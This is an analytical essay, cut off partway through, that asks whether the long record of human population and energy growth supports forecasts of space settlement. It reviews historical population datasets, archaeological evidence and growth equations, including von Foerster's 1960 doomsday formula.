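# Does 12,000 Years of Human Growth Suggest That Humans Will Settle Space?

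## The argument and what it predicts

People began to farm about 12,000 years ago, at the start of the Neolithic, or New Stone Age. Since then, the world's population has grown from a few million to more than eight billion, and the average person now uses far more energy than a Neolithic villager did. Some physicists, philosophers and macro-historians (who study very long social trends, often with simple mathematical models) have inferred from this record that humans will one day live beyond Earth.

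In *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, the independent researcher Marc Widdowson gives a simple version of the argument. He imagines anthropologists at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, tracking the size of the human population. It has grown for at least 30,000 years. The observers have no reason to think that growth will stop just when they happen to be looking, so they expect more people, and fundamental discoveries at ever shorter intervals. One small planet cannot hold a population that keeps growing this way. The only feasible way for growth to continue is for humans to spread into space, and the observers can see that humans have already visited the Moon.

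Widdowson's answer is a tentative "yes", despite several reasons for doubt. World population growth is slowing fast, and human spaceflight shrank to a handful of people in orbit after the Apollo programme. Widdowson also suspects that the size of an isolated territory limits the technology its inhabitants can reach.

### What counts as settlement

Space colonisation, or space settlement, means lasting communities off Earth that can grow and could survive without supplies from Earth. The International Space Station does not qualify, since its crew depends on cargo launched from the ground. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that colonies that depend on Earth add almost nothing to humanity's size or lifespan, because they die when civilisation on Earth dies. A few small self-sufficient colonies could outlive Earth, but they would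 add only a small population at the end of human history. Humanity's size and lifespan would increase far more if colonies could expand across their own worlds and then found further colonies.

The definition rules out some things that sound like settlement. Widdowson, for instance, counts humanity as on its way off Earth once ten million people live and work in space. Under the definition, those people would at first be a very large outpost, because the budget covers their food, oxygen and trips home. Widdowson expects the project to pay for itself later.

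### Four premises

Spelled out, the observers' reasoning has four premises:

1. Human population, energy use and technology have grown greatly since the Neolithic.
2. The causes of that growth will persist.
3. Continued growth would eventually exceed what Earth can hold, and space offers room.
4. People who can settle space will do so, as their ancestors settled the habitable lands of Earth.

The claim that growth must exceed what Earth can hold rests on the arithmetic of exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. Each year's increase enlarges the base for the next year's, so the quantity doubles in a fixed time, however large it already is. That doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. Latin America's population was growing by 2.7 per cent a year in the early 1970s, according to the aerospace writer Heppenheimer (1977), in *Colonies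 in Space*. At that rate, a population doubles in about 26 years (0.693 / 0.027 = 25.7).

Even a slower rate of 1 per cent a year doubles a quantity every 69 years and multiplies it by about a trillion after forty doublings, which take a little under 2,800 years. The physicist Freeman Dyson made this point in his 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, rounding the time to 3,000 years, a quarter of the time since farming began. He used the figure to argue that a species might come to exploit the whole energy output of its star by taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter and spreading the matter around the star in a habitable shell two or three metres thick.

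We can't tell from the formula whether a rate will hold. Heppenheimer was scathing about people who project population growth centuries ahead, saying they know how to use a slide rule but never consider how a couple decides to have a baby.

### The pressure version and the capability version

Writers combine the four premises in two ways. In the pressure version, continued growth outruns what Earth can support and drives people into space. Dyson's paper is a pure case. He argues that "Malthusian pressures" will ultimately drive an intelligent species to use everything in its planetary system. (Thomas Malthus was an English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply.) This version needs all four premises in demanding forms. Growth has to continue until the planet is full. Population or energy use has to be among the things that grow, because better technology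 alone doesn't cause crowding. And space has to absorb people or industry fast enough to relieve the pressure.

The capability version of the argument requires growth to last only until some group can afford to settle space and wants to. The argument still holds if the causes of growth disappear in the following century. It also doesn't require Earth to fill up, so the only part it needs of the premise about limits is that space has room. It depends mostly on the last premise, that people who can go will go. Widdowson describes something similar as a loophole. Even if a mass move off Earth proves too hard, occasional explorers might found settlements elsewhere, much as a few people once crossed open sea to reach Australia.

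A slowdown in population growth therefore directly weakens the pressure version, but it weakens the capability version only if wealth and technology stall too.

*Planetary demographics and space colonization*, in The Space Review, describes a further difficulty with the pressure version. A crowded world with a struggling economy would have a motive to send people away, but could not afford to ship and equip enough of them to make a difference. A world rich enough to build habitable colonies would probably be comfortable and have an ageing population, so its people would feel little pressure to leave. The objection seems right about crowding, but it is weaker if the pressure comes from a shortage of energy or materials, which could affect a rich economy as well as a poor one. Some of the best-known advocates of space settlement have based their arguments on energy.

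### History of the idea

The population-pressure version of the argument came first. In 1758, four decades before Malthus, the Danish clergyman Otto Diederich Lütken wrote an essay on whether a larger population makes a happier realm. According to The Space Review, Lütken mentioned settling other planets in it as a way to relieve crowding. Saether (1993), in *Otto Diederich Lütken*, examined whether Lütken anticipated Malthus.

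The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) proposed the same remedy for a much stranger reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, his "common task" was to use science to physically resurrect all the dead. Earth would be too small for everyone who had ever lived, so some would have to live on other planets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of rocket theory, met Fedorov at sixteen, and another article in The Space Review quotes a biographer of Fedorov who thought the meeting shaped Tsiolkovsky's ideas about space. That influence is open to dispute. Siddiqi (2016) remarks in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* that much of the English-language literature tracing Soviet space achievements to Fedorov is popular writing.

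The idea reached a wide public in the 1970s, as a reply to the debate over limits to growth. In 1970, according to the National Space Society's *The Big Idea*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began using computer models to study the consequences of continued worldwide growth. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, answered with an engineering proposal. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) rejected the orthodox belief that humanity was close to its maximum size and argued that people could build self-sufficient habitats in space. In a statement reproduced by the National Space Society, he later testified that his early research had checked whether expansion into space would soon run into growth limits of its own.

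A reader complained in a letter to Physics Today that O'Neill had ignored the problem of launching the colonists from Earth. In O'Neill's figures, Earth's population falls from 16.5 billion to 1.2 billion within 30 years, which would take roughly 500 million departures a year, plus enough to offset births.

Heppenheimer, writing three years after O'Neill, gave up the crowding argument almost entirely. Women in the 31 developed countries were having 2.2 children each in 1973, barely above the 2.1 that keeps a population level, and he expected poorer countries to follow, though probably only after their population had doubled twice more. He argued that people would settle space even though population would level off, because the world would lack cheap, safe energy. Colonists would build satellites to collect sunlight and beam the power down, at a cost as low as 0.35 cents per kilowatt-hour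 when ordinary power stations charged between 1.8 and 3. Nobody has built such a colony, so the price remains a guess.

Tinsley (1980), in *Technical Development and Colonization as Factors in the Long-Term Variation in Limits*, came closer to the view of the Alpha Centauri observers. Tinsley, a physicist, drew human population over a million years as a series of surges, first from tools and fire, then from farming, then from industry, and extended the drawing into the future with space colonies. Tinsley did not think emigration would relieve crowding on the parent world. The European colonisation of North America had done little to ease crowding in Europe, but it mattered because it created a new centre of population that developed new technology.

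Recent writing has moved from predicting one future to classifying possible ones. Baum and colleagues describe four classes, in which civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers catastrophe, undergoes a technological transformation, or expands beyond its home planet. The historian David Christian's book *Future Stories* (2022) offers a similar four, which Philosophy Now's *Immortality and A Galactic Future* lists as collapse, downsizing, sustainability and growth. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last, partly because the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. This argument by elimination relies little on the growth curve and leaves open whether civilisation expands or dies.

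Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, use the idea differently. Their argument requires only a real chance that humans will settle space, because settlement would lead to so many future lives.

### How strong a conclusion?

"Humans will settle space" can express very different predictions. A writer may think settlement is certain, likely, or only has a non-negligible chance. They may expect it within centuries or within a million years, and only in the solar system or also around other stars. These choices are independent, and the main writers have made them differently.

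| Writer | How sure | When | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson | A reasonable expectation for any intelligent species, barring accidents | Within a few thousand years of industrialising | Around the home star |
| O'Neill | Achievable, if people choose it | Within two decades of 1974 | Habitats in space |
| Tinsley | Highly speculative, but worth encouraging | Colonies on a 1,000-year scale, the galaxy in about a million years | The galaxy |
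| Widdowson, on escaping the Earth | A tentative yes | Under way by 2040 | Earth orbit first |

Dyson said only that this may have happened in other solar systems, and explicitly declined to argue that any of it would happen in ours. He wanted to tell astronomers what to look for.

Widdowson (2024) makes the most far-reaching prediction. *Last Stop on the Cosmic Journey* assumes that growth will keep accelerating and predicts that humanity will fill the solar system, then other star systems, and finally the whole universe in about 20,000 years. Widdowson calls this speculative, and treats the hostility of space and the difficulty of interstellar travel as soft limits that later discoveries will remove.

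Few writers claim certainty, though the science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke came near it. According to Physics Today (1978), Heppenheimer quoted Clarke's line that "we may be certain" of what lies ahead if humanity lasts as long as the least successful dinosaurs. Widdowson, in the earlier paper, is also confident that human destiny lies off the Earth, but acknowledges that this confidence comes from a belief that God would not have made so vast a universe to keep people on one tiny planet. Widdowson grants that a pessimist has good reason for doubt on the model alone. The same long record can also suggest extinction. In *The life and death of the human species*, the biologist Henry Gee observes that population growth is slowing for the first time in over 10,000 years, and thinks humans may well be extinct in another 10,000.

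Growth could not continue at its old pace even if humans settled the galaxy. Tinsley calculated that a sphere of colonies expanding at the speed of light adds 2 per cent a year to its volume when its radius is 150 light-years, and a smaller percentage as it gets larger.

Weak and strong conclusions are easy to confuse, as one longtermist's calculation shows. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, argues that we should not treat the chance of settling the solar system as negligible, because uncrewed craft have already travelled widely through it, government agencies and companies have seriously considered settling Mars, and known physics sets no hard barrier. Newberry estimates that a fully settled solar system might support 20 quintillion lives a century for an average of 2.5 billion years, or around 10²⁷ lives in all. Even at a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome,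 the expected number of lives is 10²¹, ten million times the 100 trillion that Newberry expects if humanity stays on Earth.

The 10²¹ figure assumes only a one-in-a-million chance that people will settle the solar system. It is huge because the future it describes would be immense, but the size of that future is not evidence that it will happen. The space probes and the absence of a physical barrier are evidence, but we would expect to see much the same things if people never settled Mars. To show that settlement is likely, rather than merely not negligible, the growth argument needs evidence that would differ depending on whether people eventually settle space. The obvious place to look for it is the 12,000-year record.

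## What grew over the past 12,000 years, and how unevenly

The growth argument rests on long records of human population, energy use, and know-how. Researchers have worked hardest on the population record.

### Population

Most long charts of world population begin with the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which researchers in the Netherlands have extended since 1997. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes version 3.2. (The Holocene is the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age.) Its estimates of world population are 4.4 million in 10,000 BCE, 232 million in 1 CE and 7.26 billion in 2015. Copernicus Land Change Lab's *Datasets* lists later versions, up to 3.5 in 2025, which add radiocarbon evidence of when farming began in Eurasia.

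The starting figure has hardly changed. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Yakovenko traces population from 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE to 8.06 billion in 2023. The series combines HYDE 3.3 up to 1799, estimates from the Swedish foundation Gapminder up to 1949, and United Nations and World Bank figures after that.

The human population grew about 1,800-fold in roughly 12,000 years. The natural logarithm of 1,800 is about 7.5, and dividing that by 12,000 gives an average growth rate of 0.06 per cent a year, or a doubling every 1,100 years. At that rate, a village of 1,000 people would gain six people in a decade.

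The world's population hasn't actually grown at that rate in any long period. These are the average rates between some of the HYDE 3.2 totals:

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4.4 to 19 | 0.03% | 2,400 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 19 to 232 | 0.05% | 1,400 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 232 to 323 | 0.03% | 2,100 years |
| 1000–1700 | 323 to 592 | 0.09% | 800 years |
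| 1700–1900 | 592 to 1,643 | 0.5% | 140 years |
| 1900–2015 | 1,643 to 7,260 | 1.3% | 54 years |

The human population doubled seven times in the 11,700 years before 1700 and another three and a half times in the next 315 years. More than nine-tenths of the increase came after 1700, so the average growth rate for the whole period hides how much growth sped up. Growth was fastest between 1950 and 2000, at 1.8 per cent a year, and slowed to 1.1 per cent between 2000 and 2015 as people had fewer children.

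### Where the ancient numbers come from

Nobody counted people in 10,000 BCE, or in most of the world in 1500 CE. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues use United Nations figures for the years since 1950. For earlier dates they rely heavily on a few compilations, including the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones joked that they did "not often" pull figures out of the sky. Guinnane warns in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that, for most countries, the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses.

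The atlas often bases its estimate of a country's population on assumptions about that country's economy, so using it to show that wealth and population rose together may be circular.

The HYDE maps look more precise than these sources allow. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues divide the national totals among present-day provinces and spread the people over a grid, favouring cells with good soil, gentle slopes and nearby water. They estimate early farmland by multiplying population by an assumed area of cropland per person, so the farmland figures can't be used to check the population figures independently.

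The error margins on these population estimates, which are partly a matter of judgement, are 1 per cent for 2000, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for 1 CE and 95 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates for 10,000 BCE range from 1 million to 20 million people. This range makes little difference to the long-run average growth rate, which is 0.075 per cent a year if the population started at 1 million and 0.05 per cent if it started at 20 million.

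The 0.03 per cent growth rate in the first row of the table is much less certain than the 1.3 per cent in the last. Published estimates of the population in 5000 BCE run from 5 million to 20 million. At the extremes, the population could have grown twentyfold over the first 5,000 years or shrunk to a quarter of its size, though a fall that large is very unlikely.

Archaeologists can also track population without these compilations, by counting and measuring settlements or by counting radiocarbon dates, which estimate how long ago a plant or animal died. They assume that more people leave behind more hearths, bones and grain to date. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* counts 5,263 dates from 1,330 prehistoric sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago and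 then declined for about a thousand years. Counting dates is less reliable for roughly the last 2,800 years, because archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically on historical periods.

Cemeteries provide a partial check on radiocarbon dates, because children and teenagers make up a larger share of the dead where birth rates are high. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares this share with the density of radiocarbon dates and finds that the two generally move together after farming arrives. The share of young dead then dips, which could be due to chance, while the radiocarbon dates show a statistically significant collapse. Both methods show when a population rose or fell, but researchers still have to guess its size.

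Collapses like this mostly disappear from the world curve. HYDE gives one estimate every 1,000 years for the period before 1 CE, according to the dataset's description, *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2*, so a boom and a bust that both happened between two estimates leave no trace. Earlier, coarser reconstructions had found a single strong phase of growth between about 8,200 and 7,200 years ago. The finer European series in *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* has two booms in that period, with almost no growth between them. Some of the world curve's smoothness may still be real, since a decline in one region can offset a boom in another.

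### Energy

Energy use has grown far more than population because the average person now uses more of it. At the start of the Holocene, a person used about 6 gigajoules (billion joules) a year, mostly as food and firewood. That is about 4,000 kilocalories a day, or twice the food energy a person needs. The world average is now about 75 gigajoules a year. There are 1,800 times as many people, each using about 12 times as much energy on average, so total use has grown more than 20,000-fold.

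Most of that energy use is very recent. From the start of the Holocene to 1950, people used about 14.6 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules), a third of it after 1850. In the seventy years after 1950, they used about 22 zettajoules. This comparison is uncertain, because if people before 1850 used twice as much energy as estimated, the total before 1950 would be slightly larger than the total after it. But no plausible correction to the pre-1850 figures would remove the steep rise since then.

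In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), the historian Ian Morris measures prosperity by a slightly different quantity, "energy capture". It includes all the energy that people take from their surroundings, such as food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. His estimates are for the most developed region of the time, such as Roman Italy or the modern United States. For the West, they are about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in 10,000 BCE, 31,000 in 1 CE, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000.

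Energy use per person rose 46-fold in this series, against about 12-fold for the world average. The average person today uses only about a fifth as much energy as the average American. The series is useful for the capability version of the argument, which needs only one rich group, but it exaggerates how much ordinary people's lives have changed.

Morris quotes the economic historian Greg Clark, who holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BCE. Morris replies that this is roughly true of food but not of other goods. Skeletons suggest that people in Columbus's day ate no better than people in 4000 BCE, but Morris estimates from excavated houses that prosperity in manufactured goods had roughly tripled.

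The evidence on ancient energy use is thin enough to allow very different estimates. Those based on Roman output per head range from 4,400 to 12,700 kilocalories a day, far below Morris's 31,000. Morris thinks they leave out most of the wood, building materials and other goods that people gathered or made for themselves. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow call attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly". That criticism seems too harsh when applied to the roughly sevenfold rise in Western energy capture between 1700 and 2000, but fair for a difference of a few thousand kilocalories between one ancient millennium and the next.

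### Technology and output

Technology has no natural unit, so researchers track things that are easier to count, such as the techniques people had at each date. Lists of these techniques show that people can lose skills as well as gain them. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, leaving a few thousand hunter-gatherers there. According to Morris, they stopped making bone needles, fishhooks and barbed spears around 6000 BCE, and had given up bone tools altogether by 1000 BCE. In northern Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s killed most Polar Inuit elders, and no survivor knew how to build a kayak. People from Baffin Island reintroduced the lost skills in 1862.

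Morris also cites a calculation by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that complex skills start to disappear once fewer than 4,000 people are learning from one another. This supports Widdowson's suspicion that a small, isolated territory limits its inhabitants' technology, although two cases and a simple model are weak evidence. An inventory also overrepresents materials that survive well in the ground, such as stone, compared with those that decay, such as string, and a plain count gives a fishhook the same weight as a steam engine.

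The size of the largest cities partly reflects how well a society is organised, because a big city needs surplus food, transport and administrators. By 1 BCE, according to Morris, Rome had a million residents and the Chinese capital Chang'an about 500,000, while no ancient American city passed 100,000. But politics also affects city size. Rome lost most of its residents as the western empire fell apart, although Europeans still knew how to smelt iron.

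World product, the total value of everything people produce in a year, is often calculated from population for the years before about 1800. There are few data on incomes from that period, so economists multiply an estimated population by an assumed income per person. Robert Lucas, a Nobel Prize-winning economist whom Morris quotes, put incomes in all societies before modern growth at the equivalent of $400 to $800 a year. Published estimates of the world average for 1750 go as low as $178 in 1990 dollars. If the assumed income barely changes over time, ancient world product grows at nearly the same rate as population, and its growth isn't additional evidence.

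Morris's comparison suggests that people became much better at running large states without becoming much richer. The population of the largest states grew thirtyfold between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE. Average incomes probably rose by less than half between 1000 BCE and 175 CE, then fell slightly by 1350.

### Booms and collapses

Some of the best-studied early population collapses happened among the farmers who spread from western Anatolia (in modern Turkey) across Europe between about 7000 and 3000 BCE. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that in most regions the population boomed when they arrived and fell within a few hundred years. Many settlements grew for several generations, then shrank or emptied. These cycles continued into the Bronze Age, but the population rose overall.

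Pollen gives separate evidence of a wider decline around 3000 BCE. When farmers abandon fields and pastures, trees return, and their pollen settles in lakes and bogs. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BCE. Forest had already returned in southern Sweden, where regrowth peaked around 3100 BCE, and similar changes took place in Denmark and Germany. Forests also returned after the Justinian plague of the sixth century and after the Black Death. Pollen evidence doesn't depend on how many sites archaeologists have dug or dated, so the decline is much harder to dismiss as a gap in the data.

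Populations of hunters and foragers fell too. *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change* finds repeated downturns from about 8,600 years ago until at least 6,000 years ago, as the climate became more variable. The south of the continent largely escaped them.

Regional growth rates estimated from radiocarbon dates are mostly below 0.5 per cent a year. At 0.5 per cent, a population would grow almost 150-fold in 1,000 years, but the world's population grew only about twelvefold in the 5,000 years before 1 CE. Fast regional growth therefore can't have lasted long, and much of it probably ended in stagnation or decline.

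Later declines followed the fall of empires. In HYDE, cropland in China halves between 1 and 800 CE, from 48 million hectares to 24 million, and in Europe it falls by a fifth. These figures are modelled partly from assumptions about population, so they reflect what historians believe happened and aren't new evidence for it. Morris estimates that energy capture fell between 1200 and 1000 BCE, and again between 100 and 600 CE. It next reached Roman levels in about 1100 CE, in China. The West didn't return to them until about 1700.

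The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. The published HYDE totals show European cropland rising from 43 million hectares in 1100 to 50 million in 1400, but they include no figure in between to show the peak before the plague. The collapse in the Americas after 1492 was large enough to appear in the totals. European conquest and Old World diseases killed a large part of the population, and modelled cropland in Latin America fell from 19.5 million hectares in 1400 to 9 million in 1700. The number of deaths is uncertain because estimates of the population before 1492 differ at least fivefold.

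Even so, the world total is higher at the end of every period in the table than at the start. Morris calls the growth "uneven and interrupted, but relentless", and notes that no shock in the last 45,000 years has been nearly large enough to return humanity to its earlier, almost imperceptible rate of change.

World population growth over the past 12,000 years is better described as persistent than steady. The long-run direction has been upward, but the rate has varied, and growth within individual regions has been uneven. This persistence is some evidence that growth has robust causes, but the rapid growth people have in mind when they imagine a full planet or affordable rockets is only about 300 years old. If the population returned to its average growth rate before 1700, about 0.04 per cent a year, it would take some 5,500 years to grow tenfold.

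### More people on the same land

Population equals density multiplied by occupied area. In *A brief history of the human population on Earth*, Malani uses this identity to separate growth into range expansion, in which people move into new territory, and intensification, in which more people live on territory they already occupy.

Much of the population growth before farming came from people spreading into new regions. Malani estimates that the world had perhaps 50,000 people when modern humans left Africa about 60,000 years ago, and 1 to 10 million by 10,000 years ago. By then, people may have lived on every continent except Antarctica, from the Arctic to the southern tip of South America. In Morris's chronology, they had reached Australia by about 60,000 years ago, Europe by 45,000 and the Andes by roughly 18,500.

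According to Klein Goldewijk and colleagues, average population density has risen from 0.03 people per square kilometre to almost 56 since 10,000 BCE. They divide by all land outside Antarctica at both dates, so these figures don't show how much of the growth came from people spreading into new territory. If people in 10,000 BCE occupied only half of the land that people live on today, moving into the other half would explain one of the population's nearly eleven doublings. Even if they occupied only a tenth, the new territory would explain little more than three. Most of the growth since the Neolithic must therefore have come from people living more densely.

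At first, most of this growth came from farming. Cropland grew from about 6 million hectares in 5000 BCE to 146 million in 1 CE, largely as farmers cleared land in regions where people already hunted or herded. Since 1700, cropland has grown more than fivefold and the population twelvefold, so each hectare now supports more than twice as many people. Some of that gain came from irrigation. Irrigated land expanded from 4.5 million hectares in 1700 to 276 million in 2015, as steam, electric and diesel pumps brought water to land that had been too dry to farm.

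Some of this growth came from settling new land. People reached most of the Pacific islands only in the last few thousand years, and Madagascar and Iceland were uninhabited in 10,000 BCE. Malani also notes that early people had not filled every habitat on the continents they occupied, so farming opened some new territory as well as increasing the population of land already in use.

Settler frontiers are a different case. Cropland in North America grew from less than 1 million hectares in 1700 to 232 million in 1950. The settlers were expanding their range, but people had already lived there for many thousands of years, so for the species as a whole this was intensification. It followed a terrible loss of the earlier inhabitants.

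The growth curve is therefore weak support for the idea that people will settle space as their ancestors settled the Earth. People had done most of that settling before the curve begins, and over the next 12,000 years their numbers grew mainly because they got more out of land they already had. Antarctica, the only continent that was empty in 10,000 BCE, still has no permanent population, only research stations that depend on supplies from elsewhere.

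## Which mathematical curve fits the growth

Forecasting from the population record requires choosing an equation to fit it. The early figures are so uncertain that several equations pass close to them, and equations that give similar values for the past can give completely different forecasts for the next hundred years.

### Three growth laws

Let N be the number of people and t the time in years, so that dN/dt is the number of people added per year. Exponential growth follows

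dN/dt = rN

where r is a fixed rate, such as 0.01 for 1 per cent a year. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting population and e is about 2.718. The population eventually passes any number you name, but it is finite on every date.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N shows that the percentage growth rate is N/C, so when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The solution takes five steps:

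1. Divide both sides by N². This gives (1/N²)(dN/dt) = 1/C.
2. The left-hand side is the speed at which 1/N falls, because the derivative of 1/N is −(1/N²)(dN/dt). So 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year.
3. If the population is N₀ when t = 0, then 1/N = 1/N₀ − t/C.
4. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year must reach zero. Here that happens when t = C/N₀. Call this date tₛ.
5. Substituting tₛ gives 1/N = (tₛ − t)/C, or N = C/(tₛ − t).

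As 1/N approaches zero, N grows without limit. Mathematicians call the date when 1/N reaches zero a singularity. If C is 180 billion, the population is 0.9 billion at 200 years before the singularity, 1.8 billion at 100 years, 3.6 billion at 50 years and 7.2 billion at 25 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

Logistic growth follows

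dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where K is a ceiling, which ecologists usually read as the carrying capacity (the largest population a territory can support with a given technology). While N is small, the population grows at nearly the rate r. At half the ceiling the rate has halved, and at the ceiling growth stops, so the curve is S-shaped. It describes fruit flies in a milk bottle and bacteria in a dish reasonably well.

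The laws are easiest to tell apart by how the percentage growth rate changes as the population gets larger. The rate stays level under the exponential law, rises under the hyperbolic law and falls under the logistic law. The human growth rate rose enormously between the first farming millennia and the late twentieth century, so neither a single exponential nor a single logistic curve can describe the whole record. The rate has fallen since then, so a hyperbolic curve cannot describe it either.

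### Doomsday on a Friday

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Mora and Amiot made the most famous hyperbolic forecast in *Doomsday* (1960). They thought the usual assumption that crowding slows growth was true of creatures that can't communicate and so compete with one another. But people can form coalitions, and in the limit all of humanity plays a two-player game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They made the growth rate depend on a power of the population N and estimated that power from the data.

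Their data were 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The typical error was about 7 per cent.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen tells Newsweek that the choice of day was a joke and points to the margin of error in von Foerster's paper, which is 5.5 years either way. The fit therefore placed the singularity somewhere between 2021 and 2032.

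Von Foerster and colleagues playfully calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

They also drew the serious conclusion that technology, having kept pace with population for a hundred generations, would probably do so for three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this they wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the average family to a little over two children. They listed space travel among the remedies that others had proposed, and regretted only that nobody could give the "space-trotters" a permit to come back. Emigration could not have helped, because by the formula's figures the population would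 have been growing by 14 per cent a year in 2020, and 3.8 billion people would have had to leave that year just to keep it level.

The table compares the formula's values with estimates of the actual population.

| Date | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 95 million | 232 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 323 million |
| 1700 | 580 million | 592 million |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion |
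| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

The last figure extends the mid-2023 total at the recent pace of roughly 70 million more people a year.

The formula held up for a surprisingly long time. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a note in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The formula overtook the real population in about 1995, and within 25 years it gave more than three times the real figure.

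The formula also did badly at the early end, where its value for 1 CE is less than half the modern estimate. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026), says that it agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. That is a good record for a formula with three constants, but those three and a half centuries are a small part of the 12,000 years.

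### Why the forecast failed

Ediev thinks the hyperbola could never have worked as a real forecast, because women can bear only so many children. The formula would have passed that limit by the start of 2025, when it implies growth of 53 per cent a year. If women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, each of them would have had to give birth more than twice that year, even if nobody died.

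Actual population growth slowed long before then. According to Ediev, the acceleration came mostly from falling death rates, especially among children, and once few children died, further declines could add little growth. People also wanted smaller families. In surveys almost everywhere, they say they would like about two children, which is close to the setting von Foerster wanted for his peoplo-stat.

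The economist Javier Birchenall (*Science*, 2026) accepts the mathematics but thinks von Foerster's paper turned a temporary demographic change into a universal law. He warns that extending today's falling birth rates indefinitely would be the same mistake. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster never expected the singularity to arrive. Rocha is right about von Foerster's intentions, since the paper proposes ways to avoid doomsday. But Birchenall's criticism still applies to the growth argument for settling space, because that argument depends on reading the curve as a forecast.

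Researchers marked the date with a conference in Vienna on 12 and 13 November 2026. The announcement, Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, promised discussion of both the value and the nonsense in predictions like von Foerster's, with sessions ranging from the mathematics of singularities to doomsdays in religion and popular culture. It gave at least as much attention to the opposite problem, a "looming population peak" and how societies might adapt to it. Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026), a Russian report that relays the Austrian broadcaster ORF, describes discussions of ageing, pensions, health care and schools. Austrian specialists are building a computer model of their country's population to study these effects. Stefan Thurner, one of the organisers, said von Foerster had chosen the dramatic wording to draw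 attention to rapid growth.

### Yakovenko's four stages

The conference's other organiser was Yakovenko, whose 2025 paper divides the record since 10,000 BCE into four stages, each with its own equation.

He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. The paper's abstract gives the "growth time", in which the population multiplies by e, as 2,080 years, but the main text gives 2,800. The shorter figure also appears on Yakovenko's web page *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, which reprints the abstract.

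The growth time of 2,080 years looks like a slip for 2,800 years, which fits the paper's other numbers much better. Yakovenko calculates that if this early growth had continued unchanged, the world would have about 0.2 billion people today. Starting from his 4.5 million people, a growth time of 2,800 years gives about 0.3 billion, and his fitted curve gives 0.26 billion. A growth time of 2,080 years gives more than 1.4 billion. Yakovenko's talk abstract, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also rounds the growth time to 3,000 years. With a growth time of 2,800 years, the population doubles about every 1,940 years.

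In the second stage, from 3000 BCE to 1700, growth is somewhat faster than exponential. Yakovenko takes the logistic equation and turns its minus sign into a plus:

dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/N_B)

Here T is the same 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. While the population is far below N_B, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential. Once the population is well above N_B, the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic. This curve also has a singularity, but not until the year 3130. If the population had followed this curve, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the real number.

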